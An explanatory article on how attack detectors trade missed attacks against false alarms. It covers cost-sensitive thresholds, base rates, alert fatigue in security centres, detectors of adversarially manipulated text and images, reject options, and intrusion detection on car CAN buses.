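# Recall and precision in detectors of malicious input: why safety-critical systems accept false alarms to miss fewer attacks, and when they should not

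## How a detector's threshold trades missed attacks for false alarms

An attack detector is a program that classifies an input as malicious or benign before, or while, another system acts on it. Examples include spam filters, programs that monitor company networks for intruders, and classifiers that AI companies run on users' requests to catch misuse. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold that an operator chooses.

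Some harmless inputs score higher than some attacks, so the detector makes mistakes at any threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but raises more false alarms. Engineers of safety-critical systems commonly consider this worthwhile, since a missed attack may kill someone and a false alarm only wastes time. They are often right, but a lower threshold can be the wrong choice when alarms trigger harmful actions or when attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false. An attacker who can trigger alarms at will may also be able to use them to do harm, without getting past the detector.

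### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A malicious input that the detector flags is a true positive (TP). One that it lets through is a false negative (FN), or missed attack. A benign input that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a benign input that it lets through is a true negative (TN). Three rates come from these counts:

- Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, TP/(TP+FN). Doctors call it sensitivity. The false negative rate (FNR) is whatever remains, 1 − recall.
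- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious, TP/(TP+FP).
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, FP/(FP+TN).

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate (FPR) because both depend on the number of false alarms. The FPR is the share of benign inputs that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. A detector can have a very low FPR and still have very low precision.

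A hypothetical detector handles 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, which is the share of inputs that are malicious, is therefore 1%.

| Threshold | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 | 70% | 1% | 41% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 7,920 | 98% | 20% | 5% |

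Each row is an operating point, the pair of recall and FPR that a threshold yields. Recall and FPR rise together because an input that scored above the old threshold also scores above a lower one. Lowering the threshold can therefore only add flagged inputs, and some of the added inputs will be benign.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the second corner with a detector that treats anything with a large red nose as a clown, so it finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Flagging inputs by coin toss gives a point on the diagonal between the corners, so a useful detector's curve lies above that line.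 Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but raising the curve requires a better detector.

The base rate appears nowhere in a ROC curve, because recall looks only at malicious inputs and FPR only at benign ones. Precision mixes the two groups. With π for the base rate,

precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1−π)·FPR).

At the middle threshold, the invented detector has a precision of 15%. With the same program, threshold and ROC curve, its precision would rise to 95% if half the inputs were attacks and fall to about 0.2% if one in 10,000 were. A developer who measures precision on a balanced set of attacks and benign inputs will therefore report a much higher figure than the detector will achieve on real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

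### Putting a price on each mistake

Choosing among the rows takes some view of what the mistakes cost. Write C_FN for the cost of a missed attack and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per input is then

π·FNR·C_FN + (1−π)·FPR·C_FP.

Suppose a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The day's mistakes then do as much harm as 3,069 false alarms at the high threshold, 1,485 at the middle one and 2,178 at the low one, so the middle threshold is best. It remains the best of the three as long as a miss is between about 20 and 186 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that range the high threshold is better, and above it the low one is.

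Even if a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, moving from the middle to the low threshold in the table does more harm than good. One more percentage point of recall catches one more attack a day, but one more point of FPR adds 99 false alarms, because benign inputs are 99 times as common as attacks. The benefit of a point of recall therefore equals the harm of a point of FPR, and the move gains 8 points of recall while adding 15 points of FPR.

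The same reasoning gives a rule for single inputs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for classifiers in general. Let p be the probability that this particular input is an attack. Flagging it costs (1−p)·C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should flag any input with at least a 1% chance of being an attack, even though many of the inputs it flags will almost certainly be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

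The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but somebody has to investigate true alarms too. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the wrong one, separately for attacks and benign inputs, leaves the best decision unchanged. If every alarm costs one review and every undetected attack costs 100 reviews, missing an attack costs 99 reviews more than catching it, and the threshold is 1/100. Elkan warns against the common mistake of measuring some costs from one baseline and some from another.

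Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the frequency of attacks has the same effect on the best decision as making a miss twice as harmful or a false alarm half as harmful. An argument about the right threshold is therefore incomplete if it considers only how harmful a miss would be, and not how often attacks occur or how harmful false alarms are.

### When the score is not a probability

All of this requires p to be a true probability, and a detector's score may not be one. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the usual definition of a calibrated detector, which is that, for example, about 30% of the inputs it scores at 0.3 turn out to be attacks. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn has a default threshold of 0.5, which is most likely not the best one for the task at hand, according to its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive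 learning*. Under the cost rule, 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

Training data also distort a detector's probabilities, because developers often train on a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic contains. Elkan proves a correction, which in terms of odds means dividing the detector's odds by the odds of an attack in the training data and multiplying by the odds in real traffic. A detector trained on half attacks and half benign inputs might give an input a 90% chance of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real inputs are attacks, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. That still exceeds a 1% threshold, but an analyst shown the original 90% would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

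The alternative is to ignore probabilities and search past data for the threshold that would have cost least. Ling and Sheng note that this needs only a correct ranking of inputs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares the two methods on models that either act on an item automatically or send it to a person for review. When a wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, the formula did almost as well as the fitted threshold for one model, with a cost per item of 0.248 against 0.234. When a wrong action cost as much as a hundred reviews, the fitted threshold did worse on new data for another model, 0.90 against 0.59, because it had been fitted to only a handful of errors. The formula was also unreliable at that ratio. For one version of the model, the threshold that should have guaranteed 99% accuracy failed to do so in 29% of the test splits.

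These were not attack detectors, but the same difficulty applies to attack detectors. In safety-critical systems, a missed attack is almost by definition far worse than a false alarm, and this imbalance puts the threshold where data are scarcest.

### Caps and composite scores

Many operators refuse to put a number on the harm from a missed attack, sometimes for good reasons. They can instead use a method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed in the 1930s, which caps the rate of one kind of error and then makes the other as low as possible. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% would pick the high threshold in the table and accept 70% recall. One who must miss no more than 5% of attacks would pick the low threshold and need enough staff to handle 2,078 alarms a day.

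A cap on one type of error is easy to write into a contract or a safety standard because it can be set without estimating how bad each error is or how common attacks are. But it still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Choosing the high threshold over the middle one makes sense only if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the people who set the cap would agree with that figure. The result also depends heavily on which error is capped.

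Researchers who want a single number often report the F-beta score:

F_β = (1+β²)·precision·recall / (β²·precision + recall).

With β = 1, the F-beta score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The usual choice for emphasising recall is β = 2. The formula gives each miss β² times the weight of a false alarm, so F2 treats a miss as only four times as bad. On the invented detector, F2 is 0.62, 0.46 and 0.20 for the high, middle and low thresholds. The high threshold scores best, but if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, errors at the middle threshold do less than half as much harm. The middle threshold's score overtakes the high one's only when β exceeds about 3.6. F-beta also depends on the base rate, as precision does, so scores from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable.

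### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson calculated how the rarity of computer intrusions affects their detection. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. If ten records make one "event", the site produces 100,000 events a day, and the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

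If the site's detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day alongside two true ones, so its precision is 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's usefulness far more than the ability to recognise attacks does. People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition it tests for is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

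Axelsson compared published test results with the required false alarm rate and found that several detectors' rates were between ten and a thousand times too high. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, did worst. Some signature detectors, which look for patterns of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that they would do as well in real use.

Axelsson's traffic figures were assumptions, and he called his probabilities subjective. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured the alerts in a working security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, quote the result as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that compromised nothing, and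 49% were correct matches on activity that had an ordinary business explanation. The centre's precision was therefore about 27% if failed attacks count as attacks, and 0.01% if they don't. Axelsson counted attempts, and by that measure the centre's precision was better than in his bad case, although it had far more alerts.

Under the cost rule, low precision alone is no reason to reject a detector. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and perfect recall produces 99 more false alarms a day than one with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and 70% recall, but it also catches 0.6 more intrusions a day. That is a good trade whenever an intrusion costs more than 165 wasted investigations, and many intrusions surely do. Axelsson's argument therefore also depends on his belief that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. In 2000 nobody had tested this in computer security.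 He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, where operators had stopped trusting alarms that were wrong half the time.

### How false alarms become missed attacks

If a detector only raises alarms, someone has to act on them to stop an attack. The system's effective recall is therefore the detector's recall multiplied by the share of true alarms that get a proper response.

If the invented detector's staff can examine 585 alarms a day, exactly the number the middle threshold produces, they catch 90 attacks. Lowering the threshold raises recall to 98% but produces 2,078 alarms a day, of which the staff can examine only 28%. If they take the alarms in no particular order, they catch about 28 attacks instead of 90, and the rest are caught too late or never. Sorting the alarms by score would avoid this loss, but the staff would then examine the same 585 inputs as before, so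 the lower threshold would gain nothing.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The figure in the title comes from a single lead analyst, who said that staff still had to look at every alarm. Most of the false alarms were "benign triggers", in which the detector matched the pattern it was built to match but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off the alarm for a database attack that uses the same two words. Such an alarm is a false positive by the definition above, since the input was benign, but raising the threshold is a poor remedy because the detector lacks the context to distinguish the sale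 from an attack.

This sample is small and was recruited through personal contacts, and the researchers claim no statistical significance for it. An earlier interview study also found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. But the mechanism has at least one famous example. In 2013 a new malware detector at the American retailer Target detected the software that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. This counted as a true positive for the detector, but when staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, nobody there acted on it. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues describe this as common practice, because security centres that distrust their alarms do not want software to disrupt the business by acting on them.

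Bedside monitors in hospitals also produce too many false alarms, but security teams can rewrite their detectors, which nurses mostly cannot do. An analyst who is tired of an alarm adds an exclusion, so that the rule no longer applies to a certain program or account. Dhananjeyan and U tracked exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations build on. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Whether an exclusion survived did not depend on whether its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given attack technique.

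The likely reason is that people review a rule when it goes off, and an exclusion stops it going off. In 2021, for example, a maintainer made a one-line edit to a rule against programs that read passwords out of Windows memory, adding one more Windows program to the list the rule ignores. Each such edit is sensible at the time, but an attacker can often use the exception. Of the exclusions based on file paths, 64.1% would cover any ordinary program with the right filename, even without special privileges. Another 33% would require the attacker to write to a protected directory first.

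SigmaHQ is a shared library, not the configuration of any one workplace, and only one of the two researchers labelled the sample used to validate the method. About half of the path exclusions also leave only a narrow gap, because they exempt a single named file. Even so, the study gives the clearest record of false alarms leading to missed attacks, because the exclusions that lower recall are written into the detector itself.

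Better rules can ease this trade-off by raising the detector's ROC curve, which changing the threshold cannot do. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how network detection rules are designed, reports that rules matching a general feature of an attack, which engineers believe will widen coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload. It also reports that one centre could use the study's design principles to reduce workload while keeping its coverage.

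### What changes when somebody is attacking

The same calculation, weighing misses against false alarms, applies to smoke detectors and cancer screening. But attackers, unlike fires and tumours, study the detector, which undermines the calculation in several ways.

Recall is an average over a set of test attacks, but an attacker can go outside that set and will look for inputs that the detector misses. Against machine-learning detectors, attackers can use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Axelsson noted that vendors cannot keep the signatures of a commercial product secret, and that in the largest evaluation at the time, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. A measured recall of 98% may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will perform against someone who has bought a copy and practised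 on it. Lowering the threshold leaves the attacker fewer inputs that evade detection, but some remain, and the defender still gets all the extra false alarms.

The base rate also changes. If a detector works, some attackers give up or go elsewhere. Attacks then become rarer and precision falls, so a successful detector can appear to get worse over time. Other attackers respond to a block by trying again many times, which raises the base rate. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate does not solve this problem, because it is valid only if the attacks themselves stay the same, and attackers change their methods as well as how often they attack.

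An induced false alarm is a false positive that an attacker causes on purpose. The cost formula treats the FPR as a property of the detector and its ordinary traffic, but someone who has learned what sets off the alarm can push the rate as high as they like, and a low threshold makes this easier. They can use these alarms to wear out the staff. Burglars have long known to take advantage of false alarms they didn't cause. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to beat an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Attackers can also use induced false alarms for denial of service, which makes a system unusable for its legitimate users, but only if the alarm triggers an action.

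### Fail-open and fail-closed

Designers choose what a system does when its detector raises an alarm or breaks down. A fail-closed system blocks the input, while a fail-open system continues to process it. Failing closed protects against missed attacks but may lock out legitimate users when they need the system. Failing open keeps the system available but may let attacks through. An attacker can crash the detector to get into a fail-open system or to shut down a fail-closed one.

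Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, describes two systems at Google that call for opposite trade-offs. Gmail users mind losing a real message much more than deleting occasional spam, so Google tuned the filter to put only 0.05% of good mail in the spam folder and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox. For account recovery, which lets people who have lost a password back in, Bursztein wants the classifier to reject uncertain requests, because accepting a wrong one gives the account to a thief. He calls that error a "false positive" because the classifier looks for the rightful owner, whereas for an attack detector it is a missed attack. Labels are reversed like this often enough that they are worth checking before comparing error rates. He also recommends human review of uncertain cases and appeals for people wrongly blocked. Both reduce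 the harm a false alarm does, which justifies a lower threshold.

The threshold that minimizes expected harm depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Suppose a missed attack does 99 units of harm. If an alarm only asks a person to review the input, and a needless review does 1 unit of harm, the detector should flag any input with at least a 1% chance of being malicious. If an alarm blocks the input, and a wrongful block does 33 units of harm, the threshold rises to 25%. It reaches 50% when a wrongful block does 99 units of harm. When a wrongful block does three times the harm of a missed attack, the threshold is 75%, so the system should let through an input that has a 70% chance of being malicious.

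## Detecting manipulated text: what a lower threshold buys and costs

Changing one or two words can fool a program that classifies text, such as a filter that separates abusive posts from harmless ones. The attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until the program classifies the text differently, while a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. Spell checkers don't catch these changes because the altered text contains no spelling mistakes.

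Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues built a detector for such texts in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022). Newer detectors exist, but this one is still a useful test case because they reported its error rates at four thresholds and suggested a low one where missed attacks would be disastrous. Readers can therefore check the usual advice for safety-critical systems against those figures.

### Removing one word at a time

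A text classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. The detector replaces each word in turn with a placeholder, runs the classifier again and records how far the original label is still ahead:

reaction = (score of the original label without the word) − (highest score of any other label without the word).

A negative reaction means that removing the word changes the verdict. This seldom happens in ordinary text, because the verdict rarely depends on a single word. In manipulated text, the wrong verdict depends on the substituted words, so removing one of them tends to restore the correct verdict.

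One of the paper's examples is a film review containing the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The classifier correctly labels it negative with a lead of 6.89, and the label stays negative, with a lead of 3.43, when "worst" is removed. When an attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", the classifier labels the review positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing "tough" changes this lead to −3.64, and removing "silly" instead changes it to −2.75, so either removal returns the label to negative. Removing "absolutely", a word from the original review, does not change the label.

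The detector sorts the reactions by size and feeds the list to a second classifier, which Mosca and colleagues trained on 1,500 ordinary reviews and 1,500 manipulated ones. The threshold applies to this classifier's score. The first three reactions affect the score most, probably because an attacker usually needs to replace only two or three words.

Because the list contains reactions, not words, the detector also works on other subjects. Without retraining, it caught 96.1% of attacks on news articles. On much shorter film reviews it still caught 85.1%, but its average F1 score fell from 92 to 74, which implies many more false alarms. In a short text, a single word often determines the classification even when the text has not been manipulated.

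The method is slow on long texts because it runs the classifier once per word. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a related detector that measures how far the classifier's internal representation of a text moves when important words are masked. The representations of manipulated texts moved about twice as far as those of ordinary ones. Unlike the earlier method, this detector needs access to the classifier's internals.

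### The published threshold table

Mosca and colleagues tested their thresholds on 1,360 film reviews, half of them manipulated. In the table below, the false positive rate is one minus the recall on clean text. The last column is recalculated and does not appear in the paper.

| Threshold | Recall on attacks | Recall on clean text | FPR | Precision as published | Precision on attacks, recalculated |
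|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 14.1% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.3% | 17.7% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

According to the paper, moving from 0.5 to 0.15 costs less than two percentage points of precision and F1. The published precision does fall by only one point, but it cannot be the share of flagged texts that are attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and clean texts, that share at the 0.5 threshold is

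0.952 / (0.952 + 0.105) = 90.1%.

Averaging precision on attacks with the share of passed texts that are clean, 0.895 / (0.895 + 0.048) = 94.9%, gives the published 92.5%. The same calculation reproduces the other three rows to within about a tenth of a point. Such averages are common in machine learning, but here they hide most of the drop in precision on attacks. Lowering the threshold reduces that precision by 5.3 points, but it also makes a "clean" verdict more trustworthy, raising the share of passed texts that are clean from 94.9% to 98.1%, which offsets most of the loss in the average.

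Even so, the lower threshold is a good choice on this test set. It catches about 22 more of the 680 attacks and wrongly flags about 49 more of the 680 clean reviews. This trade is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is surely true in a safety-critical system.

The table may overstate the detector's performance, though. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, retrained it and tested it on four text collections with several classifiers. Its accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 94.0% on balanced test sets, where random guessing would score 50%. With the same film reviews, classifier and attack as in the table, Rusert measured 80.3%, whereas the table's first row implies about 92%.

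### One attack in a thousand

Few websites receive as many manipulated texts as honest ones. Suppose instead that one text in 1,000 is an attack, and that the detector has the same recall and FPR as in the table. A million texts then contain 1,000 attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 952 | 48 | 104,895 | 0.90% |
| 0.15 | 984 | 16 | 176,823 | 0.55% |

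The lower threshold catches 32 more attacks and adds about 71,900 false alarms. The break-even cost ratio, which is how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for the move to pay, is

(benign inputs per attack) × (rise in FPR) / (rise in recall) = 999 × 7.2 / 3.2 ≈ 2,250.

On the balanced test set the same formula gives 2.25. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the base rate.

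Mosca and colleagues write that lowering the threshold makes particular sense if attacks are infrequent and extra false alarms do little harm. The first condition is backwards, because when attacks become ten times rarer, the break-even ratio becomes about ten times higher, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The advice can still be right, but only because of the second condition. If a moderator needs ten seconds to dismiss a false alarm, the extra alarms take about 200 hours, or a little over six hours for each extra attack caught. Six hours is worth spending to catch an attack that could kill someone, but not to keep one more fake review off a film site.

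Elkan's correction for a changed base rate leads to the same conclusion. If the detector's scores were calibrated for its half-and-half training set, a score of 0.5 would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack in the new traffic, and a score of 0.15 would mean a chance of about 1 in 5,700. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 already treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad would need a threshold of about 0.91.

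Stopping partway can also make sense. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises recall by 2.4 points and FPR by 3.6 points, with a break-even ratio of about 1,500. Lowering it further to 0.15 raises FPR by another 3.6 points but recall by only 0.8 points, and the ratio for that step is about 4,500. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 2,500 false alarms would do better with 0.15 than with 0.5, but best with 0.3. The 0.8-point gain is only about five reviews in the test set, so the exact figure is uncertain, but catching the last few attacks usually adds the most false alarms per attack.

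### A third answer: "unknown"

A detector with a single threshold must classify every input as either an attack or harmless. Researchers call the alternative of declining to classify an input and passing it to a person a reject option, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) traces to the 1970s. The basic result is Chow's rule. As stated in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025), if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the detector should decline whenever the most likely answer has a probability below 1 − c.

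An attack detector that can send inputs to a reviewer has two thresholds, one for review and one for blocking. The earlier costs were 99 units for a missed attack, 33 for a wrongful block and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right and p is the probability that an input is an attack, letting the input through costs 99p on average and blocking it costs 33(1 − p). Review is therefore cheapest when p is between about 1% and 97%. If a review cost more than about 25 units, it would never be worthwhile, and the single threshold of 25% would again be best.

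*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for setting such thresholds, intended for neural networks in aircraft. The monitor makes 1,000 copies of an input, each with small random changes, and counts how many receive the same label as the original. A low count suggests an attack, because an adversarial image relies on an error by the network that small changes often undo, while a genuine image usually keeps its label.

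One version of the procedure aims at recall and uses a single threshold. It tries many thresholds and sizes of alteration and keeps the pair that maximises

0.3 × (recall on genuine inputs) + 0.7 × (recall on attacks).

With these weights, one point of recall on attacks is worth 2.33 points of FPR, which would only just justify the lower threshold in the text detector's table. Katz and colleagues tested the procedure on small photographs of animals and vehicles, separately for each of ten categories and for two networks. It caught between 86% and 99% of attacks, compared with 30% to 57% for an established method. It also recognised fewer genuine images than that method in most categories, and it flagged about half of the genuine pictures of cats. The researchers conclude that the results overall fall short of aerospace certification standards.

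The other version is designed for precision and uses two thresholds. It labels inputs with a high count "genuine" and lets them pass, labels those with a low count "attack", and leaves the "unknown" ones in between for a person to examine. The operator chooses a minimum precision for the "genuine" and "attack" labels, and the procedure searches for the thresholds that meet both minimums with the highest recall. In the tests, the minimums were 85% for "genuine" and 80% for "attack", and most categories met them.

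However, the procedure calculates precision as if half of all inputs were attacks. At 80% precision, such data would produce four true alarms for every false one. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same thresholds would give a precision of about 0.4%, so nearly all the inputs labelled as attacks without human review would not be attacks. An operator would have to redo the calculation with a realistic base rate, and would probably find that far more inputs belonged in the "unknown" group.

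How much a reject option helps depends on how well the system can identify its doubtful answers. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, tested several ways of doing this, including on network traffic in which some types of attack appeared only in the test data. One classifier got 12.3% of its answers wrong. Withholding answers with confidence scores below 80% barely reduced the errors, because the wrong answers also had high scores. Adding a second model that checked the inputs themselves cut errors to 2.5%, but the system then declined to answer 22.3% of the time, and 56.1% of the answers it withheld would have been right. The share of inputs that received a correct automatic answer fell from 87.7% to 75.2%.

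The same method removed nearly all errors on data about faults in a metro system, and almost everything it rejected was an error. The number of correct results a system rejects can therefore be close to zero or very large, and an operator has to measure it.

A person or another system must also be able to handle the cases the classifier leaves unanswered. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a train can stop when its classifier repeatedly gives no answer, but an aircraft cannot, so its other systems must be able to carry on without one.

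### What it took to miss nothing

Some designers would accept almost any number of false alarms if the system missed nothing. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% recall, though its detector looks for defects in industrial parts, not attacks. A neural network first inspects photographs of electrical components and passes the ones that look sound. A second check then flags any passed part that may be defective. It alters the image slightly towards "defective" so that faint flaws stand out, then compares two kinds of heat map showing what influenced the network, one specific to its verdict and one not.

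The test set held 894 sound parts and 110 defective ones. One network on its own cleared 881 sound parts and missed 14 defective ones. With the second check it missed none, but it cleared only 250 sound parts. People would have to re-examine 645 parts to find the 14 defective ones. A milder version of the check, without the nudge, found ten of the 14 and withheld 118 sound parts, about 12 for each defect found. Finding the other four meant withholding 513 more sound parts, about 128 for each.

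The paper's 96.4% accuracy for the strict version understates what was lost, because it leaves out every flagged part and covers only 359 of the 1,004. The 100% is also uncertain, since a test with 110 defective parts would show no misses about one time in 20 even if the true miss rate were 2.7%. When Dong and colleagues applied the same check to another network, it failed to catch two of the 19 defects that network had missed.

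This trade-off may be reasonable for a factory, since rechecking a part takes little effort and 11% of the parts in the test were defective. Attacks are usually much rarer, so reviewers would check far more false alarms for each attack caught. Attackers, unlike defective parts, can also try to avoid detection.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Mosca and colleagues measured recall on attacks designed to fool only the text classifier, so their figures show how often the detector catches an attacker who does not know it exists. The paper does not test attacks that also try to evade the detector, and leaves that to future work.

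An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an input that fools both the detector and the model it protects. Average recall on a test set overstates the protection against such an attacker, who can discard every attempt that would fail and send one that works. The detector relies on a trait that known attacks share, such as a few words with an outsized effect, but new attacks need not have it. Mosca and colleagues warn that their detector could inspire attacks without that trait.

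The most recent measurements come from images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested four standard detectors against adaptive attacks, with thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images. The detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of the attacks. A lower threshold would hardly have helped. On one of the three image collections, a randomly chosen attack scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean image at most 3% of the time, so an operator would have had to flag nearly every clean image to catch many of the attacks.

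Vashagh and Razavi-Far then trained a detector on adaptive attacks. It caught 39% to 47% of them at the same FPR, so it still missed more than half. A lower threshold is quite useful for this detector. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% added about 17 points of recall. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, that gives a break-even ratio of roughly 230, a tenth of the figure for the text detector. However, the training generalized poorly to attacks that altered the image in a different way. The detector caught under 3% of those on two of the image collections, though 62% on the third.

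Evading a detector can also weaken the attack. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse a program looking for objects in a picture. When the attacker made the patch harder to detect, the patch lost its effect on the program faster than the detector lost recall. There is little reason to accept more false alarms to catch an attack that does no harm. Other detectors have to be tested case by case to see whether they force the same compromise on attackers. The four standard detectors above did not, since every attack counted in that test had already fooled the classifier.

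For the text detector, the break-even ratio of 2,250 is therefore probably too low where attackers adapt. They may shrink the 3.2-point gain in recall without reducing the extra false alarms. If they cut the gain to half a point, a miss would have to be more than 14,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower threshold. Attackers can also cause more false alarms by altering harmless texts to set off the detector. Rusert found that such changes reduced this detector's accuracy on harmless texts by 39 points on average.

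## Intrusion detection inside cars: when blocking a message is itself a hazard

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine, brakes, steering, lights and locks. They exchange messages over a shared pair of wires called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Bosch introduced in 1986. An attacker who gets onto these wires can send commands to the brakes. Engineers have built detectors that watch the bus for malicious messages, and some engineers would let the detector block whatever it flags. Blocking makes false alarms much more dangerous than in a text filter, because the detector may block a message that the brakes need.

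### Why CAN messages carry no proof of sender

Every unit on the bus receives every message. A message consists mainly of an identifier, which marks its subject and priority, and up to eight bytes of data, such as a wheel speed. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on CAN security, points out that CAN has no field for the sender. Normally only one unit uses each identifier, but nothing enforces this, so any unit can impersonate another by using its identifier.

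Cryptography could prove who sent a message, but an eight-byte message has little room for it. The 24-bit authentication code suggested in AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars, leaves only 40 bits for data. Many control units are also too slow to check a code on every message. If all units share one key, an attacker who takes over any of them can impersonate the rest. Separate keys for each pair of units would prevent this, but a unit might then have to send the same message several times. A detector is easier to add, since one monitor can listen to the whole bus.

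In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep over the internet. They got in through the mobile connection of the infotainment system, which runs the radio and navigation (Meyer, Häckel and colleagues, *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars*, 2021). From there they sent forged messages into the car's internal network to control the engine and brakes. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

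### The case for putting missed attacks first

Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) cite that recall in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* to argue that developers of safety-critical systems should judge detectors mainly by the attacks they miss. Their main example is an intrusion detector on a CAN bus. If it misses an attack, the attacker keeps control of the vehicle and may cause a fatal crash. In their view, a false alarm mostly makes a system less available or convenient.

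Gharib and colleagues also try to derive a permitted error rate from safety standards, which accept that dangerous failures will sometimes happen but require the risk to stay below a level that depends on the hazard. They analysed their example under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and placed the system in the lowest of the standard's four safety classes. From this they derived an acceptable level of 0.01, so misses may make up at most 1% of the verdicts the car relies on.

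Their procedure marks a band of detector scores as unsafe, based on where the misses fall, and widens it until the misses outside it are at most 1% of all inputs. When a score falls inside the band, the car ignores the detector's verdict and uses a backup mechanism. This is a reject option like the ones for text detectors, except that every alarm, even a false one, counts as safe to act on.

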